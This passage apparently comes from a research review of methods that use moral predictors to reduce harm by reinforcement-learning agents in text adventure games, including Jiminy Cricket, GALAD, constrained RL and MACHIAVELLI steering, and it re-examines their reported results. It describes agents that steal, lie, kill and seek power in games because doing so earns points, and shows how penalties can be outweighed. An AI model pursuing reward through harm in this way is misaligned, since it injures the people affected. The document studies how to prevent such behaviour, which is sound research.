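The same predictor leads to three different choices. Under hard shaping, the adventurer lies, because the lie's score of 0.45 is just below the threshold and so is not penalised. Under soft shaping, the lie loses 4.5 points, and the adventurer takes the lantern. With the reward penalty, theft remains the best option.

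These results depend heavily on the threshold and the size of the penalty. At the threshold of 0.39 that Hendrycks and colleagues used, the lie would also lose 10 points, and an agent under hard shaping would pick the lantern. The reward penalty fails here because it is small. A reward penalty of 10 would lower the value of the theft to −5, as hard shaping does. Hendrycks and colleagues compared a reward penalty of 0.5 with a policy penalty of 10, so their comparison varied the strength of the penalty as well as the method.

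The Jiminy Cricket agents do not always take the action with the highest value. They choose at random with probabilities given by the softmax function, which makes higher-valued actions more likely:

P(a) = exp(Q′(a)) / Σ exp(Q′(b))

The sum runs over all the actions b on the list. With no moral predictor, the adventurer steals 71% of the time. The reward penalty of 0.5 reduces this to 59%. With hard shaping, the adventurer steals only about once in 9,200 choices but lies 88% of the time. With soft shaping, it chooses the lantern 88% of the time and steals about once in 280 choices.

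An agent can still choose an action that carries a penalty of 10. If the purse were worth 15 points, hard shaping would reduce its value to 5, still more than the lie's value. And if the predictor flags every action on the list, each loses 10 points and the agent chooses as it would have with no penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues found something similar when they used the games' own moral labels as an oracle, to stand in for a perfect predictor. The agent still did some harm, which they attribute to situations where the underlying agent could not avoid it.

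Al Nahian and colleagues also used policy shaping, but their agent multiplied its own score for each action by the action's moral score. This can go wrong in the same way as multiplying rewards, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. If the agent scores an action at −1 and the classifier scores it at −2, the action gets a combined score of 2, and the agent becomes more likely to choose it than before.

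### A cap on expected wrongness

A designer may find it easier to say how much wrongdoing is tolerable than to set a price for it. In a constrained problem, the agent maximises its expected task reward on the condition that its expected wrongness stays at or below a cap d:

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

The standard way to solve this brings back the price λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent learns from the reward r − λc while a second process adjusts λ:

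λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[Σ c] − d))

The step size η sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises when the agent's behaviour is worse than the cap allows and falls when the behaviour is better, though never below zero.

Suppose the adventurer faces the same choice repeatedly, with a wrongness cap of 0.25, a step size of 1 and a starting penalty weight of 0. At first the agent steals, which has a wrongness of 0.9, so the weight rises by 0.65 per update. After four updates the weight is 2.6, and the agent switches to lying. Lying also exceeds the cap, so the weight keeps rising by 0.2 per update until it passes 5, about a dozen updates later. The agent then takes the lantern, whose wrongness of 0.05 is below the cap, and the weight starts to fall. After that, the weight stays near 5, and the agent alternates between taking the lantern and lying.

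The best policy under that cap is to lie half the time and take the lantern the other half, which gives an average wrongness of exactly 0.25 and an average reward of 3. A cap on expected wrongness therefore permits some wrong acts as long as other choices keep the average within the cap. To rule out the lie altogether, the designer would have to lower the cap to 0.05.

*Ethics in Action* (Li, Devidze and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to text adventure games. The agent has a separate neural network, M, that estimates how much wrongness will follow from an action. M is trained much like a Q-value, with costs in place of rewards, and its output replaces the expected wrongness in the update for λ. The costs, 1 for an immoral action and 0 for any other, came from the human annotations in the Jiminy Cricket games. The experiments therefore test the constraint with correct labels and don't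 show how well it would work with a predictor that makes mistakes.

The constraint also does not remove the need to choose a penalty weight, λ, as completely as the theory suggests. Li and colleagues started λ at 5 or 10, with a step size of 0.0001, and trained for at most 15,000 steps. If expected wrongness stayed one unit above the cap throughout, λ would rise by at most 1.5. Unless expected wrongness was far from the cap, the final λ would therefore depend largely on its starting value. Li and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind are sensitive to λ, and they tested an extension that also adjusts the step size during training.

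### Removing actions from the list

A player of *Zork I*, one of the Jiminy Cricket games, could type about 10¹⁴ commands at each step, far too many for an agent to evaluate. Agents for these games therefore use a small language model, the action generator, to propose plausible commands. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, put the moral predictor's judgements into this generator, a method they call action distillation.

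They trained the generator on records of people and expert programs playing other text games. Each training example pairs the last two descriptions on the screen with the command that followed. An ordinary generator learns by reducing a loss L, which is high when the generator assigns a low probability to the recorded command:

L = −Σ log P(next word | earlier words, context)

Before training, Delphi, the moral model introduced earlier, read each example and estimated the probability that the command was bad in its context. Ammanabrolu and colleagues then scaled the loss for that example:

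L_AD = λ(1 − P(bad)) · L

In this formula, λ is a constant that scales all the examples equally. If Delphi gave the same scores as the predictor in the castle example, a record of a purse theft would count for 0.1 of a normal example, a lie for 0.55 and taking the lantern for 0.95. The generator would imitate the lantern examples closely and learn little from the thefts.

The method gives bad examples less weight but doesn't train the generator to avoid them, so some wrongdoing would remain. In a given context, the loss is lowest when the generator proposes each command in proportion to its frequency in the records multiplied by its weight. If players took each of the three actions equally often, the generator would propose the lantern 59% of the time, the lie 34% and the theft 6%. If players stole ten times as often as they took the lantern, the generator would propose theft slightly more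 often than the lantern.

A 6% share could matter because the agent sees a list of proposals, and a list of 20 independent proposals would include the theft 72% of the time. A second network, which learns Q-values from the task reward alone, would then pick the theft as the most valuable option. Ammanabrolu and colleagues reduce this risk by excluding the least likely wordings during sampling. This would often remove a theft with a 6% share, but not a wrong action that was common in the records.

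Action distillation takes much less computation than running a large predictor at every step. Delphi, which has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), scores the training examples once and isn't needed during play. The generator has 117 million parameters. Delphi also receives more information than the classifier in the original artificial conscience, which was given the command without a description of the scene.

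### When a regulariser and a reward are the same

The opening example of the pharmacy robot treated a regulariser simply as a penalty on wrongness. In current reinforcement learning, the word often refers to a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The reference, also called the prior, gives a probability π₀(a) to every action, and the agent's own policy gives it π(a). The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure that Wu and Lin used in ethics shaping:

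KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The agent maximises its expected reward minus β times the divergence:

Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

A moral predictor can supply the prior. The designer gives each action a weight of exp(−λc(a)), so that wrong actions get small weights, and divides by the total Z to turn the weights into probabilities:

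π₀(a) = exp(−λc(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−λc(b))

This looks like a different method from reward shaping, but for a single choice it produces the same policy. The logarithm of the prior is −λc(a) − log Z. Putting this into the definition of the divergence gives:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log π(a) + λ Σ π(a) c(a) + log Z

The first term on the right is the negative of the policy's entropy H(π), a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The agent's objective therefore becomes:

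Σ π(a) [r(a) − βλc(a)] + βH(π) − β log Z

Z depends on the predictor's scores but not on the policy, so the last term doesn't affect which policy is best. The remaining terms are the expected shaped reward, r − βλc, plus an entropy bonus. In a one-step choice, a KL penalty towards a moral prior is therefore the same method as a moral penalty in the reward, as long as the reward version includes the entropy bonus.

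Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the best policy for any prior. They show that the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence from one particular policy π*, so the agent does best by matching that policy:

π*(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a) / β)

With the moral prior, this is proportional to exp(r(a)/β − λc(a)). For β = 1 and λ = 10, the adventurer's probabilities are exactly the same as under soft policy shaping with the softmax rule. Hendrycks and colleagues say their method can be interpreted as imposing a prior on the Q-values, which is literally true of the soft version in a one-step choice.

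The penalty on wrongness in this calculation has weight βλ, so a designer who weakens the regulariser also reduces the penalty for wrongdoing. If β falls from 1 to 0.1 while λ stays at 10, the weight falls from 10 to 1, and the adventurer steals the purse more than 99% of the time. The prior still assigns theft a probability of only about 0.02%, but the penalty for departing from the prior is now too weak to keep the adventurer close to it.

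Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) help explain the match in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence. They treat π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. A moral score can go into either factor without changing the product.

Korbak and colleagues are mainly concerned with the variety of text that a language model produces. If a model maximises reward with no KL penalty, the best policy is to produce only the highest-scoring text. The entropy bonus prevents this, but in a moral setting it also leaves some probability on wrong actions, such as the one theft in 280 choices. For absolute prohibitions, Korbak and colleagues describe a target policy that gives forbidden outputs, such as curse words, zero probability and keeps the original model's relative probabilities for everything else. Any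 policy that ever produces a forbidden output has infinite divergence from this target. A weight of exp(−λc) cannot rule out forbidden outputs completely, because it approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it.

The one-step result covers much of current language-model training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model typically receives its reward once, at the end of a response, so the whole response can count as a single choice. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for the best policy whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checking answers automatically. In such training, however, the prior is usually the language model before reinforcement learning, so the KL penalty preserves that model's habits, good or bad. The penalty is a moral regulariser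 only to the extent that the earlier model behaved well, or if the designer adds moral scores to the prior or the reward.

### What changes over many steps

In a longer task, an agent's choices affect which situations it meets next. Schulman and colleagues extend the KL penalty to this case by subtracting it from the reward at every step, and *Advantage Matching* (2026) uses the same kind of objective for training language models to reason. The best policy keeps its form, with the Q-value in place of the reward:

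π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / β)

The Q-value now includes expected future KL penalties. But the match with reward shaping no longer holds, because the total Z differs between states. The agent's actions affect which states it reaches, so the term −β log Z(s) is no longer a constant it can ignore.

The difference can be large. Suppose the adventurer must open one of two doors, both harmless to open. The first leads to a cellar with two actions, each with a wrongness of 0.9 and a reward of 5. The second leads to a hall with two harmless actions, each with a reward of 4. In the cellar, the two wrong actions have equal weights, so after the division by Z the prior gives each a probability of 50%. An agent that picks between them at random matches the prior and incurs no penalty. With β = 1 and λ = 10, the regularised agent opens the cellar door 73% of the time. An agent with the shaped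 reward and the entropy bonus loses 9 points for either act in the cellar and opens that door about 0.03% of the time.

A KL penalty towards a moral prior therefore discourages an act only relative to the other acts available at that moment. It gives the agent no reason to avoid situations in which every option is wrong. If the designer uses the weights exp(−λc) without dividing them by Z, the penalty for an act no longer depends on the alternatives, and the method again matches reward shaping.

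Policy shaping is also myopic, as Li and colleagues put it, because its penalty depends only on the immediate action and not on the wrongs that may follow from it. Suppose that taking the lantern brings the guard running, and the adventurer can then escape only by attacking two people, each attack having a wrongness of 0.95. Under soft policy shaping, the agent still prefers the lantern, and when the guard arrives, much the same amount is subtracted from every remaining option. With reward shaping, the Q-value update passes the penalties for the two attacks back to the lantern, whose total wrongness becomes 1.95. The lie's wrongness is only 0.45, so the agent learns to lie. Li and colleagues' constraint has the same advantage, because their network M estimates future wrongness.

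Whether this is an improvement depends on one's view of morality. If wrongness is added up over time, a lie becomes an acceptable way to prevent two assaults. Someone who believes lying is always forbidden would prefer a method that rules out the lie whatever happens next. Hard policy shaping comes closer to doing this.

A predictor can also judge an action by its consequences if it reads a description of them. The command alone may not reveal these, since "open the cage" might free a songbird or a tiger. Policy shaping and action distillation need a score before the agent acts, so the predictor has to judge from the command and the scene. Reward shaping can score the action after the game has described the result. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a fundamental advantage of reward shaping, although their experiments could not benefit from it because the predictor read only the command.

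The drawback is that, during training, the agent has to do something wrong before it receives the penalty. Suppose an adventurer who has already learned the three Q-values at the castle gate now faces a reward penalty of 2 for theft. The correct Q-value for stealing becomes 3, below the 4 for lying. With a learning rate of 0.1, each theft moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 3. If the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate, it steals seven times before it switches to lying. This hardly matters in a game, but a household robot that learned the same way would steal from people seven times. A neural network may generalise from the penalty to similar situations, but not reliably. A constraint has the same problem, and if λ starts at zero, the agent receives no penalty for its first wrong acts.

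Policy shaping can prevent harm from the first step, because the predictor scores an action before the agent has tried it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their artificial conscience lowered the rate of immoral actions throughout training. Action distillation also takes effect before the agent starts learning the game. Both methods can prevent only harm that the predictor detects in advance, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest combining policy shaping with reward shaping, which could also penalise harm that becomes clear only afterwards.

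The combination would also make the agent less dependent on the predictor after training. In policy shaping, the agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone, so its estimate for stealing the purse is still 5, and it steals if the predictor is switched off or misses the theft because of a change in wording. A penalty of 10 in the reward lowers that estimate to −5, so the agent leaves the purse alone even without the predictor.

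## Does a moral predictor make agents in text adventure games behave better?

Agents that use a moral predictor do less harm in text adventure games than agents that don't, and they usually score about as well. Researchers have reported this since 2021 with several predictors and ways of applying them. However, some of the reductions are smaller than the papers suggest, and the agents played so badly that they seldom reached the parts of a game where harm is rewarded.

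### Three small worlds

Al Nahian and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in three worlds built with TextWorld, a toolkit for making text games. In Playground World, a child collects sports gear, joins a team meeting and goes out to play, and can help or interrupt team-mates along the way without affecting the score. Superhero World involves a bank robbery. In Clerk World, each time the post office clerk turns to a customer or a colleague, a randomly chosen form stops earning points.

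The moral predictor was the classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*. It had learned from full sentences, so the researchers asked 50 online workers to describe how someone in the agent's role would carry out each action. They kept three descriptions per action, and the program picked one at random for the classifier to score. The researchers compared four agents. A baseline agent learned from the task reward alone, two learned from the task reward multiplied by a classifier score, and the fourth used policy shaping. Each agent trained five times in each world.

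All four agents reached the maximum score in Playground World and Superhero World. Unlike the baseline, the two agents with multiplied rewards almost always took the peaceful route in Superhero World. The agent with policy shaping also favoured it, but less consistently. In Clerk World, the agents with multiplied rewards hardly ever helped anyone. The agent with policy shaping took two to six times as many normative actions but earned only about 40% of the best score.

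Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that policy shaping balances the two goals better than methods such as summing the rewards. But their agents multiplied the rewards instead of summing them, and policy shaping did better only in Clerk World. Helping a customer earns no task reward there, so multiplying that reward by a moral score still gives zero. A sum would still reward helping, so policy shaping might have had no advantage over a well-weighted sum. Multiplication can't fully explain the result, though, because one of the agents with multiplied rewards learned to take optional actions in Playground World, even though those actions earned no task reward either.

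The classifier also rated these actions inaccurately. On average across the descriptions, it rated making fun of others as mostly normative and walking south as mostly non-normative. It rated shooting the robbers slightly above persuading them to surrender. But it rated questioning the informant above beating him, which may be why the agents still learned to take the peaceful route.

The wording of the descriptions could change what an agent learned. An agent trained separately on each of the three sets of descriptions in Superhero World strongly preferred normative actions with two of the sets. With the third, it mixed normative and violent actions because the classifier had misjudged some of the descriptions.

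The measure of good behaviour was also loose. Outside Superhero World, the researchers counted an action as normative if it was neither needed for the task nor a cause of failure. Read literally, this definition includes interrupting a team-mate as well as helping one. About 40% of two agents' actions in Playground World were normative by this measure, but some of those actions may have been rude.

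### Twenty-five commercial games

The Jiminy Cricket benchmark moved the test to games written to entertain players. They contain nearly 5,000 objects and 1,838 locations, compared with 12 locations in the three TextWorld games. Hendrycks and colleagues rated the severity of each harmful event from 1 to 3. Lying and trespassing count as 1, theft and injury as 2, and killing and torture as 3. Two annotators who independently labelled 42 scenarios agreed on the severity 95% of the time.

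An agent's immorality score is the total severity of the harm it does to others in one episode, which lasts at most 100 actions. For example, an agent that trespasses and then steals a lamp scores 3. An agent's completion is the percentage of the game's remaining points that it earns.

Agents usually get stuck early in these games, so to see more of each game they also started 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way along an expert's walkthrough. With all five starting points, the agent encountered 240% more distinct moral events. Each method needed 125 runs, one for each combination of game and starting point.

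The researchers built on an existing agent, CALM, which uses the language model GPT-2 to propose commands. For comparison, they also tested a version that chose among these commands using an untrained Q-value network with random weights.

| Agent | Immorality per episode | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Plain agent, task reward only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Hard policy shaping, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
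| Soft policy shaping, classifier | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Hard policy shaping, pleasantness model | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| Reward penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Hard policy shaping, oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

With the classifier and hard policy shaping, immorality fell from 3.13 to 1.90, or by 39%, and completion hardly changed. Hendrycks and colleagues report a 64% reduction, probably because they divided the difference of 1.23 by the lower score instead of the higher one. The same mistake would explain another figure in the paper. Immorality from the gravest acts was 0.054 with the classifier and 0.040 with the pleasantness model, which is a 26% reduction, but they report 34%.

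Two games account for half of the improvement. Immorality fell from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*. The average across the other 23 games fell by 26%, from 2.53 to 1.88. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games and rose slightly in the other three, although the researchers report that it fell in 23.

The effect was still fairly consistent, with immorality between 22% and 51% lower at all five starting points. Both agents earned most of their points early in an episode and then kept doing harm at a nearly constant rate, so ending episodes sooner would have avoided much of the harm. But the agent with the classifier did less harm even when both agents stopped after the same number of actions.

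Soft policy shaping did worse than hard policy shaping on both measures. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to noise in the classifier's scores. The threshold in hard policy shaping removes small differences in score between harmless commands, which would otherwise affect the agent's choices.

### What the classifier missed

Policy shaping lowered immorality by 3.00 with the oracle, whose labels are all correct, and by 1.23 with the classifier. The classifier therefore prevented about 41% of the harm that a perfect predictor would have.

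Some of the remaining 59% comes from missing information rather than bad judgement. The classifier read only the command, but the oracle had access to the outcome. *Patronus*, Sagar's follow-up on five of the games, describes the oracle as using the moral scores of the states that the possible actions lead to. Li and colleagues give an example from *Zork I* in which the player is up a tree, holding a bird's nest with a jewelled egg inside, and the annotators labelled "drop nest" as harmful to others. The classifier would have received only "I drop nest.", and a person could not have judged the action from that sentence either.

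*Zork I* also shows what can happen when a game rewards wrongdoing. Ammanabrolu and colleagues reproduce a passage in which the player earns points while breaking into a house and stealing from it. With the oracle, immorality in this game fell from 4.84 to 0.06, but completion also fell, from 5.32% to 2.57%. With the classifier, completion was 6.49% and immorality was still 4.32. The agent may have kept its points because the classifier missed the burglary, since a command to enter a house looks harmless without information about who owns it. Some of these differences could be chance, because there was only one run per starting point. Even so, an average loss of 0.16 percentage points across all games could include a large loss in a game that rewards harm.

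With a small reward penalty of 0.5, immorality was still 1.26 with the oracle's perfect labels, compared with 2.15 with the classifier. A developer who improved the classifier without increasing the penalty could therefore expect to remove less than half of the remaining harm.

### Filtering the proposed commands

Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested action distillation on the same benchmark with an agent called GALAD, whose action generator learns from Delphi's judgements. They ran each experiment five times. Their harm score includes harm to the agent itself and ignores severity, because crowdworkers often disagreed with the severity labels. They also replaced the game *Sherlock* with *Suspended*. Their scores therefore cannot be compared with the earlier ones, even for the same agent.

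| Agent | Harm score | Completion | Harm per percentage point completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 2.35 | 3.48% | 0.68 |
| Policy shaping with the ETHICS classifier | 1.48 | 3.39% | 0.44 |
| The same, with more game records | 2.16 | 3.62% | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% | 0.33 |
| GALAD with policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54% | 0.38 |
| GALAD with a reward penalty | 1.53 | 2.45% | 0.63 |
| GALAD trained to prefer bad commands | 2.20 | 3.49% | 0.63 |
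| GALAD with the oracle | 0.45 | 3.52% | 0.13 |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD reduced harmful behaviour by 25% and improved task performance by 4%. The 25% is the drop in harm per percentage point of the game completed, from 0.44 to 0.33. The harm score itself fell by 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26. The 4% is a relative gain over a different agent, the one with more game records, and amounts to 0.14 percentage points.

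Nearly all of GALAD's net reduction in harm relative to the policy-shaping agent came from *Suspended*, *Deadline* and *Zork I*. GALAD did less harm in 12 games, more in 12, and the same amount in one.

GALAD looks better when compared with an agent that learned from the same game records. Its generator trained on about 224,000 examples from human players and another 464,000 from programs that can play the games perfectly. When the researchers gave these records to the policy-shaping agent, its harm score rose from 1.48 to 2.16. They suspect that the records are biased towards harmful behaviour. GALAD used the same records, but its harm score was 42% lower than that agent's. However, GALAD also used a different and much larger moral predictor, Delphi. The researchers did not test an agent that used Delphi for policy shaping without action distillation, so it's unclear how much of the improvement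 came from the method rather than the predictor.

The clearest evidence that Delphi's judgements mattered comes from an agent with the same records and design as GALAD, except that its generator learned to favour commands that Delphi judged bad. This agent scored 2.20 for harm, compared with 1.26 for GALAD.

The reversed agent also completed less of the games than GALAD. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that harmful behaviour does not always help with the task, and that helping others is sometimes necessary to make progress. They add that the reversed agent also did worse than the original policy-shaping agent on every measure, but the reversed agent completed slightly more of the games, at 3.49% against 3.39%.

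Adding a reward penalty to GALAD as a second moral control did not help. Completion fell from 3.76% to 2.45%, and the harm score rose from 1.26 to 1.53. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, completion fell from 9.98% to 2.27%. Ammanabrolu and colleagues argue that pursuing two goals during training is difficult and adds noise. Their penalty was proportional to the predicted wrongness, with a weight of 10, so small penalties for harmless commands may have added up, as they did for the pharmacy robot. The penalty also relied on a smaller version of Delphi. The result is still a reason for caution about combining methods, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggested doing.

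Access to the oracle's correct labels lowered GALAD's average harm score to 0.45, so GALAD's own predictor also missed much of the avoidable harm. However, in four games, including *Zork I*, GALAD did more harm with the oracle than without it. The oracle did not lower completion in *Zork I* this time, so the large loss in the earlier experiment may not be typical.

### Learning from past play and from people

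In *Stay Moral and Explore*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023) made moral judgement part of the agent's learning, whereas the artificial conscience kept the two separate. Their system, MorAL, trains the agent to imitate selected play-throughs from its past experience, a method known as self-imitation. On its own, self-imitation would reinforce a theft that happened to earn points, so the training objective also includes a moral term. During play, the agent combines a task policy with a separate moral policy.

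Shi and colleagues report that MorAL reduced immoral behaviour and improved task performance in various Jiminy Cricket games, compared with other strong methods. In the lead author's doctoral thesis, *Towards Capable and Ethical Text-based Game Agents*, Shi (2025) writes more cautiously that immoral behaviour fell substantially while task performance remained competitive. Any gain in score may have come from the self-imitation rather than the moral part, since another agent in the thesis also performs better when self-imitation without a moral objective is used to improve its command generator.

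A fixed predictor applies the same moral standard for every user. A year later, *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced HuMAL, which learns a particular person's values from a small amount of feedback. The paper again reports less immoral behaviour and better task performance in a variety of games, based on tests with simulated and real people. According to the thesis, the trial with real people involved four participants and one game, *Zork I*, played from the start. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulated feedback, which may be more consistent than a person's answers.

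Both systems address a practical weakness of the earlier agents. Their classifier was trained on everyday scenarios, not on the game, and it repeats the same mistakes however long the agent plays. A person giving feedback during play could correct these mistakes, but someone then has to be available to answer, which the artificial conscience was meant to avoid.

### Looking beyond the next action

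Li and colleagues built a constrained agent that accounts for future harm, which policy shaping does not. They tested it on a few of the games, with three runs per setting, and compared it with the same agent without the constraint.

The constraint substantially reduced immoral behaviour. In *Suspect*, a murder mystery, it did so with no loss of score. In *Zork I* and *Witness*, the unconstrained agent could reach a higher score but did more harm. This fits the oracle result for *Zork I*, where the agent also scored lower when it had correct moral labels.

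Li and colleagues also compared the constraint with policy shaping, using the games' own labels for both. They ran each method at two settings, 5 and 10. For policy shaping, the setting was a fixed penalty, and for the constraint it was the starting value of a penalty weight that changes during training. The amount of harm depended much more on the setting with policy shaping than with the constraint. Li and colleagues intended the comparison to test this sensitivity, so it does not establish which method prevents more harm.

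An extension that also adjusts how fast the penalty weight changes had mixed results. It lowered immorality in *Witness* with a starting value of either 5 or 10, but in *Moonmist* it worked well only with 10. Li and colleagues found that larger training batches helped, particularly with a starting value of 5. A developer would still have to tune the method for each game.

The main argument for the constraint is that a minor wrong can prevent several worse ones, and these experiments leave it largely untested. The results are only total immorality and completion over training, and a lower immorality total could come from foresight or just from a stronger aversion to harmful actions. To tell the two apart, Li and colleagues would need games in which a minor wrong prevents worse ones, like the lantern and the guard.

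If a learned predictor replaced the correct labels, the estimate of future harm would include the predictor's mistakes. For example, if the predictor wrongly flagged a harmless action late in the game, the agent might learn to avoid the whole route leading there. Under policy shaping, the same mistake would affect only whether the agent chose that action.

### Weak players with little to gain from harm

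Most of the harm in the Jiminy Cricket experiments came from agents trying many commands, some of which happened to be "hit", "break" or "take", rather than from the pursuit of reward. The untrained network, which had not learned what earns points, scored 2.75 for immorality, compared with 3.13 for the plain agent after full training.

Harm of this kind is fairly easy to prevent. If the agent has no strong preference for a harmful command, a penalty of 10 is easily enough to make it choose another, and it loses nothing by switching. This may explain why the classifier lowered immorality by 39% while completion stayed almost the same. The two games with the largest improvements fit this explanation. In *Starcross*, training more than doubled immorality, from 4.34 to 10.76, but the agent made no progress, so the harm did not earn it points. In *Moonmist*, the agent with the classifier did far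 less harm and completed slightly more of the game, 9.59% against 9.26%.

A better player would do less pointless harm but more of the harm that helps it score. The expert walkthroughs involve 0.14 units of immorality for each percentage point completed, compared with 0.85 for the plain agent and 0.52 for the agent with the classifier, so skill alone reduced harm per point more than the classifier did. But an expert who plays a whole game from the start still accumulates an average immorality score of 22.76. Much of that harm is part of the route to the full score, and an agent that completes under 4% of a game encounters little of it.

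Weak agents also don't test the predictor very hard. Each agent trained only briefly and chose from a short list of proposed commands, so it had few chances to find a profitable theft that the classifier would miss. An agent that could write its own commands and plan ahead would have many more chances, and its Q-values would more strongly favour taking them.

The finding that agents can behave morally and lose almost no points therefore applies only to agents that hardly progress. A capable agent banned from all immoral actions would have to make up the points that the games award for them in other ways, or go without. It could also lose access to later parts of a game if a forbidden action was the only way to solve a puzzle. The number of points lost would vary a great deal between games. The expert walkthrough of *Deadline*, a detective story, has an immorality score of zero, so an agent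 could finish that game without harming anyone. The walkthrough of *Zork II* has an immorality score of 37.60, and an agent that refused to do any harm there would probably lose a large share of the points.

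## Can an agent already trained for reward be steered without retraining?

The artificial conscience in the Jiminy Cricket games was applied while the agent learned. But a developer may already have a trained agent that plays well and behaves badly. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why retraining might not be possible: the developer may lack access to the data, the cost may be too high, or any change to the policy may trigger a new round of approval. The remaining option is to leave the agent as it is and change how it picks actions when in use, which is called test-time policy shaping.

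Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tried steering without retraining on agents that had already learned to earn about 30% of the points in their games. Good behaviour could therefore lower these agents' scores much more than those of the Jiminy Cricket agents, which reached under 4% completion.

### The MACHIAVELLI games

The agents played games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games that Pan and colleagues released in 2023. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes in total, and the player picks from a list of choices instead of typing commands. In a scene that Mujtaba and colleagues reproduce, the player stands over a wounded man and can snap his neck, or take his water and supplies and leave him alive.

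Labels on the choices record three kinds of bad behaviour. Ethical violations come in thirteen types, such as deception, stealing and killing. Power-seeking covers physical power, money, social influence and influence over other people's well-being. Disutility means making other characters worse off.

Training took several hours per agent and game, so Mujtaba and colleagues used ten of the benchmark's 30 test games and the ten most common types of violation. They excluded very long games and any game that lacked one of the ten types, and favoured games where the violations were frequent. The results therefore come from games with many opportunities for wrongdoing.

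### Mixing two policies

The method needs one classifier for each kind of wrong. Mujtaba and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, on scenes and choices from the benchmark's training games. For each choice a, the classifier returns a number C(a), which is high if the choice probably involves that wrong. The softmax function turns these numbers into a policy that prefers innocent choices:

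P_classifier(a) = exp(−C(a)) / Σ exp(−C(b))

The agent's Q-values go through a softmax too, which gives P_agent. The final policy is a weighted average of the two:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

This is equivalent to tossing a weighted coin before every move. With probability α the classifier picks the action, and otherwise the agent does.

In the example of the adventurer at the castle gate, suppose a stealing classifier returns 3 for the purse, which corresponds to a probability of 95%, and −3 for the lantern and the lie. The last column shows the result of multiplying the two policies and rescaling to add up to 100%.

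| Action | Agent alone | Stealing classifier alone | Average, α = 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take lantern | 4% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Steal purse | 71% | 0.1% | 35% | 1% |
| Lie to guard | 26% | 50% | 38% | 88% |

The averaged agent still steals 35% of the time, because the old agent makes half of the moves. The classifier makes the other half without using points, so it picks the lantern as often as the more valuable lie. Multiplying nearly eliminates the theft and keeps the agent's preference between the other two actions. Both methods earn an average reward of about 3.8 points.

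### What the steering cost

Points are a percentage of those available. Violations and power-seeking are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. The morally trained agent had an artificial conscience during training. The oracle picks actions using the benchmark's labels.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for reward only | 29.67 | 162.05 | 163.67 |
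| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 103.1 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| Morally trained | 27.65 | 105.70 | 106.31 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82.3 | 89.4 |

Mujtaba and colleagues claim "superior alignment" over earlier methods, including moral training. They point to the agent with α = 0.5, which had 62 fewer violations on this scale than the agent trained for reward. But an agent that chooses at random also has 62 fewer, so the steered agent's advantage over a random one is 3.6 points.

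Moral training looks considerably better than steering. When both agents committed about 106 violations, the morally trained agent earned 27.65 points and the steered agent earned 19.2. Steering at α = 0.5 removed another 6 violations, but the agent then earned little more than half as many points as the morally trained agent. A developer would prefer that setting only if they cared about violations and not at all about the game.

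The claim is better supported for a single kind of wrongdoing. Each steered agent had one target, and the violations in the table are averages over agents with different targets. An agent with α = 0.5 scored 89 on average for the wrongdoing it was steered against, compared with 109 for the morally trained agent. The scores for deception were 79 and 98. This comparison is somewhat biased towards steering, because it compares ten specialised agents with one that had to avoid every kind of wrongdoing at once.

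It's also doubtful that the classifiers caused most of the fall in violations. Mujtaba and colleagues also ran the agents with the sign of C(a) reversed, so that the classifiers steered them towards harmful choices. At α = 0.2, the reward-trained agent's violations fell from 162 to 108 when it was steered towards harm, and to 106 when it was steered away. Killing fell from 162 to 117 in agents steered towards killing. Points dropped to about 19 in both cases.

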